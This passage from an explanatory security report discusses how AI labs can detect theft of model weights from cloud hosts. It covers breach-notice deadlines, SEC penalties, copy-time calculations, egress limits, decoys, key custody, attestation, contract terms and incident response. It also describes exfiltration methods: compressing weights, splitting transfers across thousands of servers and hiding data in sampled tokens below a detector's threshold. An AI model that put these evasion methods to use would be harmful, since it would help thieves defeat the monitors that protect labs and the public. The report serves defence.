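The only deadline certain to apply to the lab is the one under the EU code, which falls 25 days after the provider discovered the theft. The lab hasn't broken any of these rules by learning late, because each deadline starts when the lab learns of the theft. But the Irish authority could have known about the theft 19 days before the lab did. The authority can warn the public or order the provider to do so, though it might hesitate during an investigation.

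Whether the provider has broken its contract depends on the wording. If it promised notice within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, it is 17 days late. If it promised only to avoid undue delay, it could say it needed the time to confirm what the intruder took. If the 72 hours run from a formal declaration, the provider could declare a breach on 19 March, tell the lab on 22 March and be on time.

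The lab's deadlines would also come earlier if it detected the theft itself. If it found convincing signs on 10 March, its report under the EU code would be due on 15 March, a week before it heard from the provider. It could warn others sooner, but would have to write its first report without the provider's logs.

### Penalties for understating a breach

A notice can meet all these deadlines and still be misleading. In October 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined four technology companies almost $7 million in total for misleading investors about breaches. All four had found intruders connected with the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a software company whose updates Russian hackers had tampered with.

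| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Breaches were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two, and lost gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | An intruder had read a "limited number" of emails | The intruder had also opened at least 145 shared files |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Generic warnings about intrusions | Intruders had been in its network |
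| Mimecast | $990,000 | An intruder had taken some code and credentials | What kind of code it was, and how many encrypted credentials |

The companies settled without admitting or denying the findings. Mimecast most resembles the trust providers because it protects other companies' email. Like LastPass in 2022, it announced a theft of source code but omitted facts that would have shown how serious the theft was. Flagstar, a bank, paid $3.55 million that December over its statements about a 2021 breach.

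These penalties were small. Unisys paid roughly 0.2% of its 2023 revenue of about $2 billion. The SEC was also protecting investors, so a cloud provider that misled a lab in a private email, while saying nothing to the market, might not have broken the same rules.

The SEC has since pulled back. Two of its five commissioners had objected to the October penalties, arguing that the agency was second-guessing companies and punishing them for leaving out immaterial details. One of the two became acting chairman in January 2025.

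The SEC had already lost most of its case against SolarWinds itself. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed the claim that SolarWinds had misled investors when it first announced the attack. The SEC had complained that the company described a flaw that "could" let attackers in, when it knew they had already reached some customers. The judge found that the announcement as a whole conveyed how serious the attack was, and noted that SolarWinds was early in its investigation. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

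The judge's reasoning sensibly protects companies that give honest early notices. It would also make it harder to punish a provider that knew of a theft but said only that a theft was possible, if the rest of its announcement sounded serious enough.

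## How can a lab find out without waiting for the provider?

A lab can watch for theft of its weights using its own copies of logs, traffic meters, decoy logins and encryption keys. All of these depend at least partly on the provider, because the weights run on its machines, but several could alert the lab long before the provider sent a notice.

Early warning matters more for weights than for most secrets because the lab can't disable a stolen copy. The thief can run the model on their own chips, retrain it to drop its safeguards and pass copies to others. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points out that adversaries can easily deploy stolen weights that took hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. The stolen copy loses value only as newer models overtake it.

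A warning is most valuable while the model is still being copied, because the lab can stop the copy. A later warning still lets the lab protect its other secrets and prepare others for misuse of the model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than all of it. If so, an alarm just before the copy finishes is much more valuable than one just after.

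### How long copying takes

The time depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection:

time = size in bits / bits sent per second

Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief would need about 2.2 hours to copy them at 1 gigabit per second, or 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

The thief can also compress the weights first. Companies compress models too, but their versions have to run quickly, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model about 16-fold, then restored it by training it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used. The restored model's accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They think larger models might shrink 100-fold or more, but they extrapolated this from how accurately they could reconstruct the weights.

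| Speed of the connection | One terabyte | The same model compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

In the seven breaches at RSA, DigiNotar, Okta, LastPass and Microsoft, customers were notified between about 17 and 110 days after the first known access. A thief copying the weights at 10 megabits per second would have finished before the notice in every case. To make the copying take 17 days, the shortest of these delays, the lab would have to limit the thief to about 5.4 megabits per second. If the thief compressed the weights 16-fold, the limit would have to be 0.34 megabits per second, which is less than an ordinary video call uses.

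A slower copy also gives the lab more chances to notice. In the simple model that Brown and colleagues use, the lab has the same chance *p* of noticing on each day, and the copy takes *T* days. The thief finishes unnoticed with probability

(1 − *p*)^*T*.

If *p* is 5%, a thief who needs 9.3 days to copy the weights succeeds 62% of the time. Compression cuts the copying time to 14 hours and raises the chance of success to 97%. At 1 megabit per second without compression, the chance falls below 1%. An alarm that misses a thief on Monday will often miss the same thief on Tuesday, whereas these figures assume that each day's chance of detection is independent.

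### Copies of the provider's logs

A cloud customer can usually have its logs sent to a second system as events happen. If the lab hosts that system with another company, an intruder who takes over the lab's cloud account can't erase the copies. The logs should cover logins, changes to permissions, new machines and every read of the weight files. The State Department caught the theft of its email in 2023 with an alert rule on such logs, and BeyondTrust caught the misuse of its Okta session in a similar way.

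The lab still relies on the provider's software to write the log entries. In September 2024, a bug in Microsoft's monitoring software, introduced by a fix for another logging problem, stopped some logs from reaching the company's logging platform. The affected products included Entra, Microsoft's login service, and Sentinel, which customers use to search their logs for attacks. In a notice to customers quoted by Business Insider, Microsoft dated the fault to 2–19 September and said it was unrelated to a security breach. Techzine reported that Microsoft started investigating on 6 September but didn't fix the problem until the 30th, and ChannelE2E reported that the disruption lasted into early October. The end dates may differ because some services took longer to recover.

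Microsoft said that the logs were only partly incomplete and that it had told every affected customer. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data and had not been told. Nobody has linked an attack to the gap. Still, a customer who searched the September logs would have seen incomplete records, perhaps without knowing it.

Exported copies of the logs would have had the same gaps. A lab can look for gaps by reading a harmless test file every few minutes and raising an alarm if the matching log entry doesn't arrive. This would catch a complete stop in logging, but it could miss a fault that drops one entry in ten.

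Some actions leave no log entry. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw in Entra that could have let an outsider act as any user in almost any organisation. An intruder could have read the organisation's directory, including its users, permissions and security settings, without leaving anything in the victim's logs. Changes would usually have been logged, but they would have looked like the work of a genuine administrator. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's record in the public catalogue, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

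Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later. Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused it. SecurityWeek notes that Microsoft told customers in a September notice that they didn't need to do anything. The fix required nothing from them, but they had to rely on Microsoft to know whether someone had already read their directory. Mollema published a search that customers could use to find suspicious changes, but it couldn't detect reads.

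A lab may not hear about flaws like this one. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* (2026) found that cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help. Microsoft and Google have said since 2024 that they will publish the critical ones, but each decides for itself which flaws are critical.

### Metering and limiting what leaves

Weights are far larger than passwords or keys, so a thief has to move an unusual amount of data. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary" limits on the data that can leave the systems holding its weights. Anthropic's security systems can block a theft that shows up as unusual traffic. The company expects eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to finish before the company noticed.

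An enforced limit on outgoing data works even if nobody is watching. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that over the network. A service that answers millions of users has to send out a lot of data, but text compresses much better than weights usually do, so the lab can compress the replies and set a tighter limit. The paper also suggests having the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full replies.

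The limit has to cover the whole site. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe a thief who controls 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 megabits per second. No single server's traffic would look very odd.

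The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest. It puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines within a network that has no outside connections, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave each one. The limit should make theft over the network too slow to be worthwhile, even if every alarm fails. This relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The draft is mainly for labs that use AI to do their own research, not for public chatbots, and the group behind it aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029.

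A limit on the provider's own switches is less reliable, because an intruder with the provider's administrative powers might be able to raise it. At a site built for one lab, the lab can realistically avoid this by installing its own meter where the cables leave the building. That isn't realistic in an ordinary cloud region, where many customers share the same equipment. There, the lab can at least compare the provider's security logs with the provider's billing records for outgoing data, so that an intruder would have to falsify both.

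*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes logging as "essential" at data gateways, the machines that transfer data in and out. It adds that high-security sites can also limit the speed of their gateways. The draft also warns that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily or even hourly. With failures this frequent, staff could easily mistake a theft for another fault.

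Meters on the main network miss weights that leave by other routes, such as the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, or a disk carried out in a bag. They also do little to protect a lab's research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a brief conversation can be enough to reveal some of these.

### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

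A thief who controls the servers could also hide the weights in the model's replies to accounts the thief has set up. A meter would show normal traffic. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, developed a way to check the content of the replies.

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token and uses a random number to choose one. If the random numbers come from a known starting value, a second computer with the same model can repeat the calculation and should nearly always choose the same token. A thief hides data in the replies by making the server choose different tokens, so the replies no longer match the second computer's results. Small differences between machines also cause mismatches, and the researchers measured how many to expect.

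In their example, checking the replies increases the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the model might not be worth much. They tested the method on four openly available models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds a test that the lab can repeat after every reply without increasing the risk of a false alarm over time. But some attackers who knew the starting value could send a few hundredths of a bit per token without setting off the alarm within 250 replies. At three hundredths of a bit per token, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 270 trillion tokens, but sending a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights from a badly protected backup could complete the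 theft by sending out just the key. The LastPass thieves likewise got the encrypted backups and the means of opening them by different routes.

The computer that checks the replies needs its own copy of the weights and has to be somewhere the intruder can't reach, ideally at another company or on the lab's own premises.

### Decoys and hidden marks

A decoy credential is a login or access key that looks useful but that no legitimate person or program uses. Any attempt to use it is a strong sign that someone has been reading files they shouldn't. A lab could leave decoys in its cloud storage, configuration files and the support tickets it sends to the provider. In 2023, a decoy in a file sent to Okta support might have alerted the customer as soon as the intruder tried it.

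The decoy should lead to a system that the lab runs, so that the alert doesn't pass through the provider. Decoys are cheap and cause few false alarms, but they only catch thieves who try them. Someone who goes straight for the weights may never see one, and a careful intruder may suspect a key that seems too easy to find. Untouched decoys are therefore very weak evidence that nobody has broken in.

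The lab can also put a hidden mark in the weights. Brown and colleagues compared three ways of protecting weights and found marking the most promising because it took few resources and was fairly hard to remove. If a lab marked each host's copy differently, it could tell which host a stolen copy came from. But it would first need to get hold of the stolen copy, and it would have no opportunity to do so if a government kept the model for its own use.

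### Who holds the encryption key

A lab that controls the key to its encrypted weights can log every request for the key. A request from an unfamiliar machine, or at a time when the lab hasn't started any new servers, is a warning that doesn't depend on the provider's storage logs.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) compares three places to run the system that holds the key.

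| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key service, under the lab's account | Easiest to set up | Someone who takes over the account or the provider can change who may use the key |
| A machine the lab controls, perhaps at another company | The provider can't change the rules or the log | The lab has to build the system securely and connect it over an outside network |
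| Inside protected hardware at the host | The key never leaves that hardware | Hardest to build |

For early warning, the second option is probably the best of the three, because the lab decides whether to release the key and keeps the record of that decision. The third protects the key itself better. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it is effectively required for the top two of the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND set out in 2024. For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the key system offline except when a server needs to load the weights, so that any request at another time would fail.

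The key log doesn't help once a server has loaded the model, because an intruder who can read the server's memory doesn't need to request the key.

### Hardware that proves what it is running

Confidential computing closes part of this gap by using hardware to shield a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The lab checks the hardware remotely before it releases the key, a process called remote attestation:

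1. The server starts the program that will run the model inside a shielded area of memory.
2. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of that program and signs a report containing the fingerprint and a temporary public key.
3. The lab's key system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the lab approved.
4. If they match, the key system encrypts the decryption key so that only the shielded program can open it, and sends it.

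If an intruder alters the program or tries to load the weights on an ordinary machine, the check fails and the lab has a record of the attempt. The lab no longer has to trust every administrator at the provider. AWS also promises in its service terms that its operators have no access to customers' data on its Nitro servers, and an outside firm has reviewed the servers' design.

The lab still has to trust that the hardware's secret signing key hasn't leaked and that the hardware reports fingerprints correctly. It also has to trust the approved program, which could contain a mistake that leaks the weights. The lab and the provider can each build the program from the same source code and compare the results to check that nobody has added anything to the finished version.

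Thiergart and colleagues write that the protections on current AI chips fall short of what their standard requires, and that makers generally don't promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine. If an attacker defeats the hardware's protections, the attestation reports may still look normal. A passed check is therefore good evidence that the right program started, but much weaker evidence that nobody has copied the weights since. It also covers only the machines running the model, so an unprotected backup elsewhere remains easy to steal.

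RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, fixed software and very restricted physical access. Builders could start now with proven technology. But the restrictions would be impractical for most commercial services, so RAND recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

### Why weights have no public register

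Website owners once depended in a similar way on certificate authorities such as DigiNotar to notice and admit false certificates. Certificate Transparency largely removed that dependence. An authority now submits each certificate to public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Major browsers reject certificates without enough receipts. Website owners, or services working for them, search the logs for certificates the owners never requested.

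The logs are built so that their operators can only add entries. The operator of each log regularly publishes a short fingerprint calculated from everything in it, and anyone can check that a new fingerprint extends the previous one. If an operator removed an old entry, the new fingerprint would fail this check.

Someone who breaks into a certificate authority today must therefore either log the false certificate, where Google or anyone else can find it, or leave it out and have browsers reject it. This lets others discover a breach without waiting for the authority to disclose it, though the system doesn't prevent false certificates and helps only if somebody searches the logs.

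This works because a false certificate is useless until a stranger's browser accepts it, and the browser can require a public record first. Stolen weights don't have to pass a check like that, because a chip runs whatever model its owner loads. Even if future chips ran only registered models, a government could use older chips or make its own.

The lab could still use the logging method. If its key system recorded every release of the decryption key in an add-only log, with fingerprints published elsewhere, neither an intruder nor a dishonest insider could delete an entry unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues call for tamper-evident logs of attestation checks. A key-release log would reliably show every authorised loading of the model, but it would not show a thief reading the weights from memory.

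### What to ask for in the contract

A contract can give the lab some of the information its own tools can't collect. The terms below go well beyond the providers' standard terms, which require notice only after an actual breach and often leave the timing vague.

| Clause | What it should require | What it would fix |
|---|---|---|
| Notice on suspicion | A call within 24 hours of any credible sign that an intruder has reached systems that can read the weights or their keys | The provider can't wait until it has confirmed a theft |
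| Raw logs | Continuous copies of the original entries, including access by the provider's staff, with the originals kept for at least a year | The lab doesn't have to rely on a summary, as the US Commerce Department did in 2023 |
| Named contacts | Security staff on both sides who answer the phone at any hour | A warning doesn't get stuck at a support desk, as BeyondTrust's did |
| Audit rights | Inspections by the lab or an agreed outside firm, every year and after any incident | The lab can check the provider's account |
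| Drills | At least two unannounced tests a year | Both sides find faults before a real theft |
| Subcontractors | The same duties for every company that can reach the machines | The provider's own suppliers can't become a blind spot |

The last clause matters because hosting providers use other hosting providers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches at Fireworks, which supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. The second began on 23 October, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later, they used that provider to reach the machines and take more customer data. Fireworks described both breaches in an updated notice on 9 November. Even a Fireworks customer with an excellent contract would have depended on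 what the cloud provider had agreed to tell Fireworks. Thiergart and colleagues recommend passing security requirements down the whole chain of suppliers.

In a useful drill, the lab would create a worthless file the size of a model and have its own staff copy it out of the data centre with an ordinary employee's login. One senior manager at the provider would know about the test, but the security team would not. The lab would record when an alarm went off, when somebody understood it and when the provider called the lab. It would then have measured this provider's detection and notification delays, rather than guessing them from Okta or LastPass.

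Providers have reasonable objections to some of these terms. Raw logs from shared machines could reveal other customers' activity, and notifying labs of breaches that are only suspected would produce many false alarms. The first problem mostly disappears when a cluster serves only one lab, and for shared machines an outside auditor could read the logs on the lab's behalf. Phoning two or three people about a possible false alarm takes little effort, and the lab could promise to keep the call confidential.

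A lab may not be able to get these terms. The Atlantic Council argues in a brief that the organisations building the most important AI systems can't demand transparency from the companies they depend on. This seems too pessimistic for a lab that spends billions of dollars a year with one provider. A lab has the most leverage before it signs, but the brief also warns that buyers may put quick access ahead of security when computing is scarce.

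### Acting on a vague first notice

Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends that AI companies prepare a specific plan for the theft of weights and allow for intruders who have been inside for a long time. Suppose that a provider emails a lab: "We are investigating unusual activity in a management system. We have no evidence of access to customer data." The lab doesn't know which system, since when, or how hard anyone has looked. It could act in this order:

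1. **Confirm the message.** Phone the named contact on a number the lab already has, and write down the time.
2. **Slow any copying.** Cut outgoing traffic at the site to the minimum that users need, block large transfers and stop releasing decryption keys to newly started machines.
3. **Save the evidence.** Copy every available log before old entries expire, and ask the provider in writing to preserve its own records and its suppliers'.
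4. **Replace other secrets.** Change the logins and keys that the intruder could have reached, from machines outside the affected site.
5. **Ask for limits.** Find out the earliest possible date of entry, everything the affected system could reach, and which logs the investigators have searched. If the notice names a product, ask whether that name covers the lab's machines.
6. **Compare traffic with the size of the model.** Add up the outgoing data that nobody can explain since the earliest possible date of entry.

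The second step may alert the intruder. When passwords have been stolen, defenders sometimes do better to wait and learn how far the intruder has got, but a thief on a fast connection could take a whole model in the time it takes to arrange a meeting. The lab should therefore normally slow the traffic first and investigate afterwards. The main exception is a site where existing limits already rule out a quick theft.

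A lab will often find out too late to stop the weights from being copied. But suppose restricting the site costs the lab $5 million a day and a completed theft would cost it $10 billion. A day of restrictions is then worthwhile if it has more than a 0.05% chance of preventing the theft.

The traffic comparison can narrow the possibilities. If the lab's meter recorded 40 gigabytes of unexplained traffic, the thief couldn't have taken an uncompressed one-terabyte model over that connection. Compressed 16-fold, the model would still be too large, at 62.5 gigabytes. Compressed 100-fold, it would be only 10 gigabytes, so the lab couldn't rule out a theft if it believed that such extreme compression worked on its model. If there were only 2 gigabytes of unexplained traffic, the lab could be fairly confident that the thief hadn't taken the whole model by that route.

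The lab may never get a definite answer, so it should also decide in advance how long to wait. After a week, for example, it could start acting as though the thief has the weights unless the evidence makes that unlikely. It would tell its government and its other hosts, and warn the organisations most exposed to whatever the model does best, such as finding flaws in software. Labs, like providers, can be reluctant to disclose a breach. IAPS notes that OpenAI didn't report a significant 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no link to a foreign government.
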